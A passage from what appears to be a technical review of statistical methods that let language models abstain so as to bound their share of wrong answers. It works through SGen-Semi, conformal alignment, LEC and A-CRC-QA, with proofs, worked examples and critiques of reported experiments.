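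The published algorithm also sets its ceilings as fractions of the observed share of wrong answers, so the ceilings depend on the labels. The union bound does not cover ceilings chosen this way, but it would cover a list fixed in advance, such as 1% to 5%.

### When unlabelled answers help

At δ = 0.05, the 40 errors among 200 labelled answers give an ordinary binomial bound of 25.2%, so adding the 5,000 unlabelled answers made the bound worse, at least at this ceiling. They help only if the classifier is very good. If it had agreed with all 200 human labels, the combined bound would have been about 23.3%.

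Much of the loss comes from bounding the three rates separately, which allows for large estimation errors in all three at once. Einbinder and colleagues reduce this loss by applying the same identity block by block. They divide the unlabelled data into one block per labelled example. For each block, they take the average pseudo-labelled error and add the true error minus the pseudo-labelled error on the corresponding labelled example. These sums are i.i.d. and their expected value is the true error rate, so one bound using the whole of δ is enough.

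In the table's example, the standard deviation of the estimated FDR falls from 2.8 percentage points with human labels alone to 2.1 with both sources. Under a normal approximation, the upper bound falls from 24.7% to 23.4%. But normal approximations can be unreliable with few labels. With 130 labelled images and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the version of Einbinder and colleagues' method that uses such an approximation missed its target 18% of the time. Their finite-sample version remained valid but was more conservative.

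They also offer a simpler method for right-or-wrong outcomes, which in effect drops the false non-entailment rate and adds together exact binomial bounds on the other two rates. It did best in their image experiment when labels were scarce, but the block method overtook it as the labelled set grew. Both methods get their pseudo-labels from a fixed model, so neither has a gap like the one in Lemma 2.

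SGen-Semi itself does not rely on pseudo-labels alone. It computes an ordinary binomial bound U_L from the labelled answers and the three-part bound U_P from the pseudo-labels, and combines them as

w_L · U_L + w_P · U_P.

Here w_L and w_P are upper bounds on the labelled and unlabelled shares of accepted answers. These bounds use a further allowance δ_W, set to 0.00001 in the experiments. The formula follows from splitting the FDR into the parts from labelled and unlabelled answers.

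But if labels are missing at random, as the proof assumes, the FDR is the same in both parts, so U_L and U_P bound the same number. The smaller one is then a valid bound whenever both hold. The weights add up to at least one, so the weighted average is never lower than the smaller bound and is usually higher. In the example, 5,000 of the 5,200 accepted answers are unlabelled, so the average stays close to U_P even when U_L is smaller. Reporting the smaller bound would have no downside and would make δ_W unnecessary.

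In experiments covered in a later section, SGen-Semi used three quarters of the labels and answered about as many questions as the fully supervised SGen-Sup, which used all of them.

### What Theorem 1 promises

SGen-Semi computes the combined bound at each confidence threshold in a binary search and divides every allowance by the number of steps. Let Ŝ be the selection rule it returns, Û the bound it reports for that rule, and δ = δ_E + δ_S + δ_W. Theorem 1 states that

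P( P(the answer does not entail the reference | Ŝ answers) ≤ Û ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability refers to a new question from the same distribution, and the outer one to the draw of the calibration set.

The theorem bounds the FDR by Û, which can exceed the requested ε. If no threshold in the search meets the target, SGen-Semi returns the one with the lowest bound it found. A user who asked for 10% may receive a rule with Û = 17% and has to decide whether that is acceptable. Lee and colleagues call this a "controllable" guarantee to distinguish it from one that always meets ε. Lee, Kim and colleagues' poster on the method under another name, *Semi-supervised Selective Generator Learning for Trustworthy Language Generation*, states that the FDR is at most ε if Û ≤ ε, and at most Û otherwise.

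Later work on code uses the same fallback. In *Towards Functional Correctness of Large Code Models with Selective Generation*, Jeong, Kim and Park (2026) judge generated programs by running automatically generated unit tests on them. In an earlier version, *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025), the algorithm returns the lowest bound it can reach when the target is infeasible.

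The probability δ covers both cases together, which matters when the target is unattainable. Suppose every available rule has a true FDR above ε, δ is 0.02, and by chance one calibration set in fifty yields Û ≤ ε. Every certificate issued is then false, yet the theorem holds. A team that keeps recalibrating with fresh data until it gets a certificate will eventually get a false one.

The theorem's proof also inherits the gap described in the previous section, because the labels steer the search for the confidence threshold.

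### Selecting with two scores

The bound holds for any fixed selection rule, so the rule can use more than one confidence score. Lee and colleagues use the probability that the model assigns to its own answer and a self-consistency score. To compute self-consistency, they have the model answer the question several more times with different random seeds, then average the entailment scores with each new answer as the premise and the original answer as the hypothesis. A fluent guess may have a high probability even when the repeated answers contradict it. A rule that requires both scores to pass their thresholds would reject that guess.

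The general class is called "neuro-selection functions". Such a function computes several weighted combinations of features of the question and its answer, and the system answers only if every combination passes its own threshold. In the published method, the features and weights are fixed, and SGen-Semi learns only the thresholds. It runs three searches, one for each of the two scores alone and one for both together, and gives each search a third of δ.

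The two-score search nests one binary search inside another. With 12,000 calibration questions, each search takes 14 steps, so the nested search visits 196 pairs of thresholds. After all the divisions of the default δ = 0.02, the published algorithm tests each false entailment ceiling at a failure probability just under one in a million. Certifying a ceiling of 5% then takes at least 273 accepted answers with human labels, compared with 77 if a single test used the whole δ. A grid of 14 thresholds for each score, fixed before anyone reads the labels, also has 196 pairs and needs as many labels, but the choice of which pairs to test would no longer depend on the labels.

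Among the searches that succeed, SGen-Semi picks the rule with the highest Û, on the reasoning that a bound close to ε usually means more answers. Like SGen-Sup, the published algorithm can return a last threshold that failed its test, but it mistakenly marks the search as successful if any visited threshold met the target. Picking the highest Û then favours rules that failed the test, although Theorem 1 still holds for the reported Û.

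By Lemma 4 in the previous section, raising the threshold τ never raises the FDR if the score is perfectly calibrated. With such a score, the share of right answers among those accepted equals their average score, which is at least τ, so the FDR is also at most 1 − τ. A threshold of 0.9 would keep it at or below 10%.

Perfect calibration is not enough to control the FDR at every level, though Lee and colleagues present it as a sufficient condition. If 60% of the answers are right, a score that gives every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but the FDR is 40% at every threshold that accepts any answers. Meeting a low target also requires a score that separates some mostly right answers from the rest.

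### What the proof assumes

The i.i.d. assumption, which Lee and colleagues name as a limitation, also covers the unlabelled questions. Near-duplicates are especially misleading there, because the pseudo-labelled error rate looks precise due to the large number of unlabelled answers. In the example, 5,000 answers give a margin of 1.2 percentage points. If they come from 250 distinct questions, each appearing 20 times, the margin should be about 5 points.

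The proof also requires labels to be missing at random. Answers must be chosen for human labelling at random, each with the same probability regardless of the question, the reference and whether the answer is right. Annotators who skip hard cases break this condition, as does a team that saves effort by labelling only the answers the classifier rejected. In the table, such a team would label 44 answers, find 10 of them right, and estimate the false non-entailment rate at 10/44, or 23%, instead of 5%. It would estimate the false entailment rate at 0%, because it labelled none of the accepted answers. The identity would then put the FDR at 0% − 23% + 22% = −1%, when the true value is 20%, and more labels chosen the same way would make this estimate look more precise without correcting it.

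The safe procedure is to draw answers for labelling at random and label every one drawn, counting undecidable cases as wrong. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* instead reduces the labelling needed by keeping only machine-made labels that pass a statistical test. This can produce a cleaner dataset, but answers selected for their reliable labels are not a random sample, so their error rate does not estimate the system's FDR.

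The unlabelled questions must come from the same distribution as the labelled ones and as the questions users will ask. Einbinder and colleagues state the same condition for their methods. Public datasets are a tempting source of unlabelled questions because they have plenty of references, which questions from a user log usually lack. Suppose the labelled answers come from users and the 5,000 unlabelled ones from an easier trivia dataset, where the classifier rejects only 12% instead of 22%. The bound in the example drops from 28% to about 18%, below the true FDR of 20%.

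The proof also assumes that the human labels are correct. If annotators accept one wrong answer in ten, a true FDR of 20% is measured as 18%. Annotators who can see the classifier's output may just agree with it. If they do, both correction rates shrink towards zero, and the bound applies to the FDR computed from the classifier's labels rather than the true FDR. Jeong and colleagues avoid human labels by running tests, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

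The entailment classifier must stay fixed, like the language model and its scores. If a team trains the classifier on the labelled answers it later uses for calibration, the classifier will disagree with the labels less often on those answers than on new ones, and the estimated false entailment rate will be too low.

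## Proofs that hold on average or over a batch of questions

The binomial bounds protect against an unlucky calibration set, but they do so by accepting fewer answers. With 1,000 accepted calibration answers, a target of 5% and δ = 0.05, the exact bound allows at most 38 errors, although 50 would match the target. Conformal alignment and LEC are meant to recover some of that margin with guarantees that hold only on average over calibration sets. Conformal alignment selects answers from a whole batch of test questions together, while LEC, like the binomial methods, sets one threshold and applies it to each question as it arrives.

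### A p-value for each test answer

Gui and colleagues developed conformal alignment by adapting the selection procedure of Jin and Candès to language models. The method first trains its own confidence score. In their main experiments, they use 20% of the labelled questions to tune features, such as the agreement among 20 sampled answers, and 50% to train a small model that predicts from those features whether an answer is right. The remaining 30% form the calibration set. The small model must not be trained on the calibration labels, because its scores would then fit the calibration answers better than new ones.

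For test answer j with score sⱼ, the conformal p-value is

pⱼ = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers scoring at least sⱼ) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that wrong answers rarely score as high as the test answer. Right calibration answers affect the p-value only through n. If the labelling criterion marks one of them as wrong, it therefore raises the p-value of every test answer that scores below it. Gui and colleagues give an example from TriviaQA, where the model named the club in the film *Cabaret* as the "Kit Kat Klub". The reference answer was "KitKat", so the word-overlap criterion counted the model's answer as wrong, although its score of 0.505 was well above that run's cutoff of 0.388.

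If the test question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, then for any t

P(answer j is wrong and pⱼ ≤ t) ≤ t.

We can prove this by replacing the score of every right answer with minus infinity and keeping the scores of wrong answers unchanged. The n + 1 modified scores, including the test answer's, are still exchangeable, so the test answer is equally likely to hold any rank among them. If it is wrong, its p-value is its rank from the top divided by n + 1. Its p-value can then be at most t only if it holds one of the top t(n + 1) ranks, and the test answer has at most probability t of holding one of those ranks.

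This inequality limits the probability that an answer is wrong *and* has a small p-value. A system that answered only the questions with a p-value of at most 0.10 would give wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions, but the share of wrong answers among those it gave could be far higher. Jin and Candès show this with a set of molecules of which only 3% are active against HIV. About 80% of the molecules that a conformal prediction method with 90% coverage labelled as active were inactive. At 99% coverage, more than 35% still were.

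### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on ten questions

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure closes this gap by accounting for how many answers the system gives. It sorts the m p-values in the batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most εk/m, and selects the answers with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 answers, 30 of them wrong, the target is 20%, and the batch has ten questions. The limit then rises by 0.02 with each rank.

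| Test question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Wrong calibration answers scoring at least as high | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Limit εk/m | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

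The largest k that passes is 5, so the system answers questions 1 to 5. Question 3 exceeds its own limit, but the system still answers it because questions 4 and 5 pass.

The procedure amounts to a cutoff on the score. Gui and colleagues show that it picks the lowest cutoff s at which an estimate of the error rate is at most ε:

m/(n + 1) × (1 + wrong calibration answers scoring at least s) / (test answers scoring at least s).

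Based on the calibration set, an estimated 9% of questions receive a wrong answer at a cutoff of 0.84, or 0.9 in a batch of ten. The system gives five answers, so the estimated share of those answers that are wrong is 0.9/5 = 18%. Including question 6 would raise it to 1.4/6, or 23%.

The decision about one question therefore depends on the others in the batch. The system declines question 6 in this batch, but it would have answered if a user had asked that question alone, because the p-value of 0.14 is below the limit of 0.20 for a single question. For a batch of one, the batch FDR is the probability that the system answers and is wrong. Seven of the ten questions would pass alone. If 70% of all questions pass that way and 20% of all questions pass with a wrong answer, about 29% of the answers given are wrong, even though the batch guarantee at 20% still holds.

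A chatbot that runs the procedure separately for each incoming question therefore gets a much weaker guarantee than the target suggests. The method suits work that arrives in batches, such as Gui and colleagues' second application, which selects machine-written chest X-ray reports to pass on to doctors.

### How exchangeability enters the proof

Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumed independent p-values. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) points out that conformal p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration data. If few wrong calibration answers happen to score high, all the p-values in the batch are too small. The batch guarantee still holds under this dependence, as the following proof shows.

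1. For each test question j, take the expected value of a fraction that equals one divided by the number of answers given if the system answers j wrongly, and zero otherwise. The batch FDR is the sum of these m expected values, so it suffices to show that each is at most ε/m.
2. Suppose the system answers question j and is wrong. Move answer j into the calibration set and recompute the other p-values, with j's own comparison taking the place of the fixed 1 in the numerator. For test answers that score no higher than j, nothing changes. For those that score higher, the p-value falls by 1/(n + 1), but the system was already answering these questions. Setting pⱼ to zero changes nothing either, for the same reason. The number of answers given, R, therefore stays the same.
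3. Computed this way, R depends on which n + 1 answers are in the enlarged pool, but not on which of them is the test answer.
4. Fix the pool and the rest of the batch. By exchangeability, each answer in the pool is equally likely to be the test answer, so the probability that j is wrong with pⱼ ≤ εR/m is at most εR/m. Dividing by R leaves ε/m.

For step 4, the theorem requires each test question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions given all the other test questions. This holds for i.i.d. questions and for a random split of one dataset. It fails when two users in a batch ask the same question, because once one copy is known, the other is no longer interchangeable with a calibration question, even if each copy on its own looks like a typical draw. Jin and Candès also have a version of the theorem that uses weighted p-values to handle covariate shift.

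### The smallest possible p-value

No p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), even for an answer that outscores every wrong calibration answer. The procedure gives k answers only if their p-values are at most εk/m. If it gives any answers, it must therefore give at least m/(ε(n + 1)), which is a fraction 1/(ε(n + 1)) of the batch, whatever the batch size.

Gui and colleagues use 500 test questions and between 100 and 2,000 labelled questions, and they use 30% of the labelled questions for calibration. At a target of 5%, the limit is as follows.

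| Labelled questions | Calibration questions | Smallest p-value | Fewest answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.0323 | 323 |
| 500 | 150 | 0.0066 | 67 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 0.0017 | 17 |

With 30 calibration questions, the system withholds every answer unless at least 323 of the 500 test answers outscore every wrong calibration answer. That requires a very good model or a lucky draw of calibration questions. With 600 calibration questions, this minimum hardly matters.

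A Bonferroni correction would be much stricter, since every selected answer would need a p-value of at most ε/m. For 500 questions at 5%, the system would need at least 9,999 calibration questions to give a single answer. Because of this limit, Jin and Candès cut the test set to 1,000 molecules when they compared the two approaches on the HIV data, so that the Bonferroni method could select anything.

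*Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) gives another reason power can suffer. It argues that conformal p-values tend to be more conservative than oracle p-values, which require knowing the true distribution, and that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can then miss many candidates worth selecting.

### LEC: a constraint in place of a ratio

The FDR is awkward to calibrate because the threshold affects both its numerator and its denominator. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, remove the fraction. If the system sometimes answers, P(wrong | answered) ≤ ε is equivalent to

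E[answered and wrong] − ε · E[answered] ≤ 0,

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The name LEC stands for "linear expectation constraints". Each question contributes a loss of 1 − ε if the system answers it wrongly, −ε if it answers correctly, and 0 if it abstains. The FDR meets the target exactly when the average loss is zero or less.

LEC adds up these losses on the calibration set and picks the most lenient threshold at which the total is at most −1. For k errors among m accepted answers, this means (k + 1)/m ≤ ε, so LEC adds one to the error count before comparing the share of errors with the target. With a 5% target, 20 accepted answers without an error are enough, while the binomial bound at δ = 0.05 requires 59. Among 1,000 accepted answers, LEC allows 49 errors and the binomial bound allows 38.

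We can apply the rule to the ten questions from the start, four of which were answered wrong. With a target of 40%, each right answer lowers the total by 0.4 and each wrong one raises it by 0.6.

| Answers accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer added | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
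| Total loss | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The total is at or below −1 when 3, 5, 6 or 8 answers are accepted. LEC picks 8, which sets the threshold at 0.48, and two of those 8 answers are wrong.

The same sum works for two models in sequence, where the second receives the questions that the first declines. One adds up the losses of the answers the system gives, from either model, and chooses both thresholds together. Wang, Aniri and colleagues found that calibrating each model separately at the same target did not control the pair's error rate. This is plausible, because the second model receives only the questions that were hard for the first.

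On CommonsenseQA at a target of 5%, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted 20.3% of questions on its own, LLaMA-3.1-8B accepted 33.4% on its own, and the two together accepted 33.9%. The pairing therefore mainly reduced computation, because the smaller model gave about half of the answers.

### Why the loss is not monotone

The totals in the table fall and rise as the threshold gets stricter because dropping a wrong answer lowers that question's loss from 1 − ε to 0, while dropping a right answer raises it from −ε to 0. Neither tightening nor loosening the threshold lowers the loss for every question, so one step of the standard proof no longer holds.

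LEC borrows that proof from conformal risk control, a general method for keeping an average loss below a limit. Let τ̂ be the threshold chosen from the n calibration questions, and let τ* be the hypothetical threshold chosen from those questions and the test question together. The choice of τ* treats all n + 1 questions alike, so by exchangeability the test question's expected loss at τ* equals the expected average loss over all n + 1. The method keeps that average within the limit. The extra error in the count makes τ̂ at least as strict as τ*. If a stricter threshold can never increase a question's loss, the test question's loss at τ̂ is no higher than at τ*, which gives the guarantee. With LEC's loss, this last step fails whenever the test answer is right and τ* accepts it but τ̂ does not.

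Lin and Dong make this point when they introduce A-CRC-QA, their version of the method. They conclude that the standard finite-sample theorem of conformal risk control does not apply to this loss, and they claim only asymptotic control.

### LEC's finite-sample theorem

Wang, Aniri and colleagues nevertheless state a finite-sample theorem that P(wrong | answered) ≤ ε, averaged over calibration sets, assuming only that the calibration and test questions are exchangeable. Their proof does not introduce τ*. It replaces the test question's expected loss at τ̂ with the average loss over all n + 1 questions at τ̂, then uses the fact that the calibration losses sum to at most −1.

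That replacement is valid for a threshold fixed in advance, but not for τ̂, because LEC chose τ̂ for its low total on the calibration questions without using the test question. On average, the calibration questions therefore look better at τ̂ than a new question does.

A simple case shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose the model gets 30% of questions wrong, the score is unrelated to whether an answer is right, and the target is 25%. The questions are i.i.d., so the theorem's assumption holds. If the four highest-scoring calibration answers are right, their losses total −1 and LEC returns a threshold. This happens with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. Lower thresholds can also qualify, which raises the chance that LEC returns one to about 60% when the calibration set is large. Whenever it does, each answer the system gives still has a 30% chance of being wrong, so P(wrong | answered)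 is 30%, above the target.

A larger safety margin cannot fix this. Any method that ever answers does so after some pattern of calibration scores and labels, and that pattern can arise, perhaps very rarely, when the score is noise and the model is wrong too often. Abstaining after every other pattern does not help, because the FDR is conditional on answering. A finite-sample average guarantee therefore requires an assumption about the model or the score in addition to exchangeability.

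The other guarantees avoid this problem. The batch FDR counts an empty selection as zero, so frequent abstention lowers it. A high-probability guarantee may fail in a fraction δ of calibration sets, and the misleading patterns can fall within that fraction.

The gap in LEC's theorem probably matters little in ordinary use. If the score separates right answers from wrong ones reasonably well and the calibration set is large, adding one more question barely moves the threshold, so τ̂ and τ* seldom lead to different decisions on the test question. In the experiments of Wang, Aniri and colleagues, the average error rates stayed below the targets. The theorem for two models has the same gap, and searching over pairs of thresholds makes it easier for the method to fit the calibration labels by chance.

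### What A-CRC-QA proves instead

Lin and Dong keep LEC's loss but require its total to stay below a margin at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. This rules out thresholds that pass only because the total happens to be low there by chance. The margin is roughly 1 − ε, slightly smaller than LEC's.

As printed, the rule has the same defect as COIN's formal definition. Each right answer lowers the total by only ε, so at a target of 15% it takes six to reach the margin of 0.85. Unless about six answers tie for the highest score, the first threshold fails and rules out all the others. Ties are common when the score counts agreement among ten sampled answers, but much less common when it is a probability over multiple-choice options. Lin and Dong still report thresholds for such probabilities on every split at that target with 1,000 calibration questions, so their code probably differs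 from the printed rule, which is a reason for some caution about their figures.

The theorem assumes i.i.d. questions. As the calibration set grows, the observed average loss approaches the true average loss at all thresholds simultaneously, so the true average loss at the chosen threshold can exceed zero only by an amount that shrinks to zero.

To turn this into a statement about the FDR, we have to divide the average loss by the answer rate. If the true average loss is 0.01, the FDR is 2 percentage points above the target when the system answers half of all questions, and 20 points above when it answers 5%. The theorem therefore also assumes that the expected answer rate stays above some positive level as n grows. This excludes the noisy-score example, where LEC's threshold accepts a shrinking share of questions as the calibration set grows.

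The argument also applies to LEC's own rule, because the convergence covers every threshold at which the observed average loss is zero or less. The added condition may make the chosen threshold more stable from one calibration set to the next, but the asymptotic guarantee holds without it.

The two papers control the same quantity and both average over calibration sets, but they differ on whether exchangeability is enough at a finite sample size. The example with the noisy score shows that Lin and Dong are right. They do not state the disagreement openly. When they run LEC for comparison, they describe its rule as a "finite-sample linear expectation condition" and do not comment on its theorem.

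### CIC and its algorithm

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* proves the high-probability guarantee for its method, CIC, with a preset list of K thresholds, using either the exact binomial bound or Hoeffding's bound at level δ/K.

The theorem is stated for exchangeable questions, and the paper treats exchangeability as equivalent to identical distribution. But the proof assumes i.i.d. questions, and exchangeability alone is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether all questions, calibration and future, come from an easy source on which the model is never wrong or a hard one on which it is wrong 10% of the time. The questions are exchangeable, and the overall error probability is 5%. But half of all calibration sets, however large, contain no errors, so the error count is not binomial and the upper bound falls below 5% about half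 the time. The bound still holds for the error rate on the source the coin selected, which may be enough for an operator, but it does not hold for the overall error probability, which is what the theorem bounds.

The published algorithm departs from the theorem more seriously by trying every calibration score at the full δ and keeping the most lenient one that passes, as COIN does in practice. The paper justifies this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method stops at the first failure and the algorithm does not. The paper recommends a preset list for "theoretical strictness".

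### Calibrating once

Like an average guarantee, the batch guarantee does not protect an operator who calibrates once and draws an unlucky calibration set. Suppose that above some cutoff the system answers 25% of questions, and that 8% of all questions receive a wrong answer, so the true FDR is 32%. A set of 99 calibration questions contains about eight such errors on average, but about 9% of sets contain four or fewer. With four, conformal alignment estimates the FDR at 5%/25% = 20%, so the cutoff meets a target of 20%. If the operator keeps reusing that calibration set, on average about a third of the answers in each new batch will be wrong.

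The table compares what the proofs offer such an operator, provided that future questions keep the same distribution.

| Method | What the proof establishes | What it means for one calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound on a preset list, including CIC's theorem | For i.i.d. questions, an FDR of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ | The chance of having a rule that exceeds ε is at most δ. |
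| CIC's published algorithm | Nothing, because the theorem covers a different procedure | The chance of exceeding ε may be larger than δ, by an unknown amount. |
| Conformal alignment | Under exchangeability given the rest of the batch, a batch FDR of at most ε, averaged over calibration sets | An unlucky set can push the error rate above ε in every batch. With one question per batch, the guarantee limits only the share of all questions answered wrongly. |
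| LEC | No finite-sample guarantee, because the stated theorem is false. The asymptotic argument for A-CRC-QA applies. | There is no proven limit at any given n, and a threshold that only just passes may well exceed ε. |
| A-CRC-QA | For i.i.d. questions and an answer rate that stays above zero, an average FDR of at most ε in the limit | The excess over ε shrinks as n grows, but the theorem gives no figure for it at any given n. |

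## Experiments on random splits of one dataset

To test a method, researchers usually take a dataset with reference answers, have a model answer every question, and randomly split the results into two parts. They choose the threshold on one part and count the wrong answers that pass it in the other. Most repeat this with 100 or more random splits and report averages.

### Natural Questions with two older models

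Lee and colleagues used Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. They labelled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B. They used 80% of each model's labelled answers for calibration and the other 919 and 1,475 for testing. They set ε = 25% and δ = 2%. For each model, SGen-Semi used three quarters of the calibration labels and 10,000 unlabelled questions.

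SGen-Semi answered 73.3% of the test questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo, at a reported FDR of 0.159, and 31.7% with Alpaca-7B, at a reported FDR of 0.069. Both FDRs are far below 0.25. Lee and colleagues call this gap a limitation and write that the bound may need to be tighter, especially for Alpaca.

But these figures appear to be shares of all test questions, not of the answers given. One baseline answered 3.3% of Alpaca's test questions, or 49 questions, at a reported FDR of 0.0068. Even one error among 49 answers would give 0.020. The reported figure matches 10 errors among all 1,475 test questions, and the other error rates for both models on Natural Questions also match whole numbers of errors divided by the size of the test set. Dividing by the number of answers given produces quite different rates.

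| Method and model | Answers given | Wrong answers | Reported FDR | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGen-Semi, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 674 of 919 | 146 | 0.159 | 21.7% |
| SGen-Semi, Alpaca-7B | 468 of 1,475 | 101 | 0.069 | 21.6% |
| SGen-Sup with self-consistency, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 790 of 919 | 203 | 0.221 | 25.7% |
| SGen-Sup with self-consistency, Alpaca-7B | 612 of 1,475 | 145 | 0.098 | 23.7% |

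On this reading, SGen-Semi still met its target for both models, but only by about three points. The bound looked loose for Alpaca only because the system answered so few of its questions.

Lee and colleagues report that SGen-Sup, which uses all the calibration labels, answered 75.4% of questions for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 29.6% for Alpaca, close to SGen-Semi's results. Those figures are averages over two confidence scores. With the better score, self-consistency, SGen-Sup answered 86.0% and 41.5%. SGen-Semi has the advantage of choosing between the scores itself, but a team that already knew which score to use would have answered more questions with SGen-Sup, at a somewhat higher error rate.

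As a baseline, Lee and colleagues ran the same kind of search with exact match in place of entailment labels. They repeated the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment on 100 random splits. SGen-Sup found a threshold whose bound met the target every time, and the baseline never did.

In the same 100 splits, the methods that met the target during calibration had test error rates below 0.25 at the 98th percentile, which Lee and colleagues take as confirmation of the guarantee. If they computed these rates like the others, as wrong answers divided by all questions, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a system that answers 73% of questions would stay below 0.25 even with an FDR of 34%.

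Two heuristic baselines used the entailment classifier's labels as if they were correct and had no guarantee. Lee and colleagues ran each baseline with two scores and two models. In seven of the eight runs, fewer than 25% of the answers given were wrong, and in the eighth, 25.2% were wrong (34 of 135). A low error rate on one split is therefore weak evidence that a method has a valid guarantee.

Lee and colleagues also tested SGen-Semi on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with a target FDR of 15%. It answered 85.0% of them at a reported FDR of 9.2%, or 10.8% after the same correction.

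### When the test error rate exceeds the target

SGen-Sup's error rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 25.7% (203 of 790 answers), above the 25% target. As with COIN, this does not refute the guarantee, because the error rate on a finite test set varies by chance. A rule with a true FDR of exactly 25% would make at least that many errors about a third of the time.

The same noise affects every split in a repeated experiment. Suppose the target is 15%, a rule's true FDR is 14%, and the system answers 500 questions in each test set. The test error rate will exceed 15% in about one test set in four, even though the rule's true FDR is below the target. A rule with a true FDR of 16% will appear to meet the target in about three test sets in ten.

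To allow for this, one can compare the number of errors with what would be surprising if the true FDR were exactly at the target. With 500 answers and a target of 15%, the threshold is about 89 errors, or 17.8%, because a rule with a true FDR of 15% would make that many less than 5% of the time. Even such a rule may reach the threshold by chance in a few of 100 splits.

What counts as a failure also depends on the guarantee:

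- For a high-probability guarantee, the share of splits whose test error rate exceeds ε can be higher than δ, because it includes test noise.
- For an average guarantee, single splits above ε are no contradiction at all.
- For an asymptotic guarantee, no result at one calibration size can refute the theorem. The informative result is how the error rate changes as the calibration set grows.

The method of averaging over splits also matters. The mean of the splits' error rates corresponds to the batch FDR, while the fraction of wrong answers after pooling all splits corresponds to P(wrong | answered). The two are close when the answer rate varies little between splits.

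Repeating the split 100 times is also less informative than collecting 100 new datasets, because every split reuses the same questions. If a fixed threshold accepts 2,000 answers in the whole dataset and 200 of them are wrong, a calibration half with only 90 errors leaves 110 for the test half, and the fewer errors the calibration half has, the more the test half must have. Averaging over more splits reduces the random variation from dividing the dataset, but not the variation from collecting it.

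### A-CRC-QA and its competitors at a target of 15%

Lin and Dong tested A-CRC-QA on conversations about short passages (CoQA) and multiple-choice medical questions (MedMCQA). LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered each question once, and every method used the same answers, scores and 100 splits. A CoQA answer counted as right if its word-overlap F1 score against a reference answer was at least 0.5. The table averages the results for the two models. In the first row, the threshold only has to keep the calibration error rate at or below 15%, with no margin for sampling error.

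| Method | CoQA: error rate | Answered | Splits above 15% | MedMCQA: error rate | Answered | Splits above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 16.4% | 58.6% | 64% | 16.7% | 64.3% | 68.5% |
| LEC | 14.8% | 49.5% | 25.5% | 14.6% | 62.0% | 19% |
| A-CRC-QA | 14.3% | 46.2% | 12.5% | 13.8% | 58.7% | 8% |
| Exact binomial bound | 12.4% | 39.1% | 2.5% | 11.8% | 51.4% | 1.5% |
| Hoeffding's bound | 11.0% | 33.3% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 44.9% | 0% |

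As the proofs suggest, the binomial methods are the most cautious, and LEC and A-CRC-QA are closer to 15%. Lin and Dong describe the share of splits above the target as a diagnostic that their theorem does not control, and recommend reporting it next to the average.

However, some of the reported numbers do not fit together:

- To see what their extra condition on stricter thresholds contributes, Lin and Dong also ran A-CRC-QA without it. The remaining rule is almost the same as LEC's, since the two margins differ by about as much as one right answer. Yet this version exceeded the target in 65% of splits on CoQA and 72% on MedMCQA, while LEC did so in 25.5% and 19%.
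- On MedMCQA with LLaMA, a threshold that accepted half the answers had an error rate of 19.1%, so 9.6% of all questions received a wrong answer. A-CRC-QA answered 55.3% at an error rate of 13.9%, which is 7.7% of all questions. A more lenient threshold on the same score accepts every answer that a stricter one accepts, so it cannot give fewer wrong answers. Averaging over splits is unlikely to explain so large a gap.
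- On CoQA, the split error rates had a mean of 14.3% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If they followed a roughly normal distribution, about a third would lie above 15%, compared with the reported 13%.

The average error rates are plausible, since a rule of this type should average slightly below its target. The share of splits above the target is much less certain, and so is the claim that A-CRC-QA is more stable than LEC.

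With more calibration questions, the results moved in the direction the asymptotic theorem suggests. On CoQA, increasing the number of calibration questions from 100 to 1,500 raised the average error rate from 12.7% to 14.5% and the answer rate from 30.8% to 48.0%. The share of splits whose error rate exceeded the target fell from 26% to 12%. With 100 questions, the method found no acceptable threshold in 8% of splits.

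A-CRC-QA answered far fewer questions at lower targets. At 5%, it answered 11.6% of questions on CoQA and 9.8% on MedMCQA, and found no threshold in 16% and 22% of splits, respectively. The choice of score made a smaller difference. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning. Replacing it with a score that also weights words by importance raised the answer rate from 39.1% to 42.6% with LLaMA on CoQA.

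### CIC on TriviaQA

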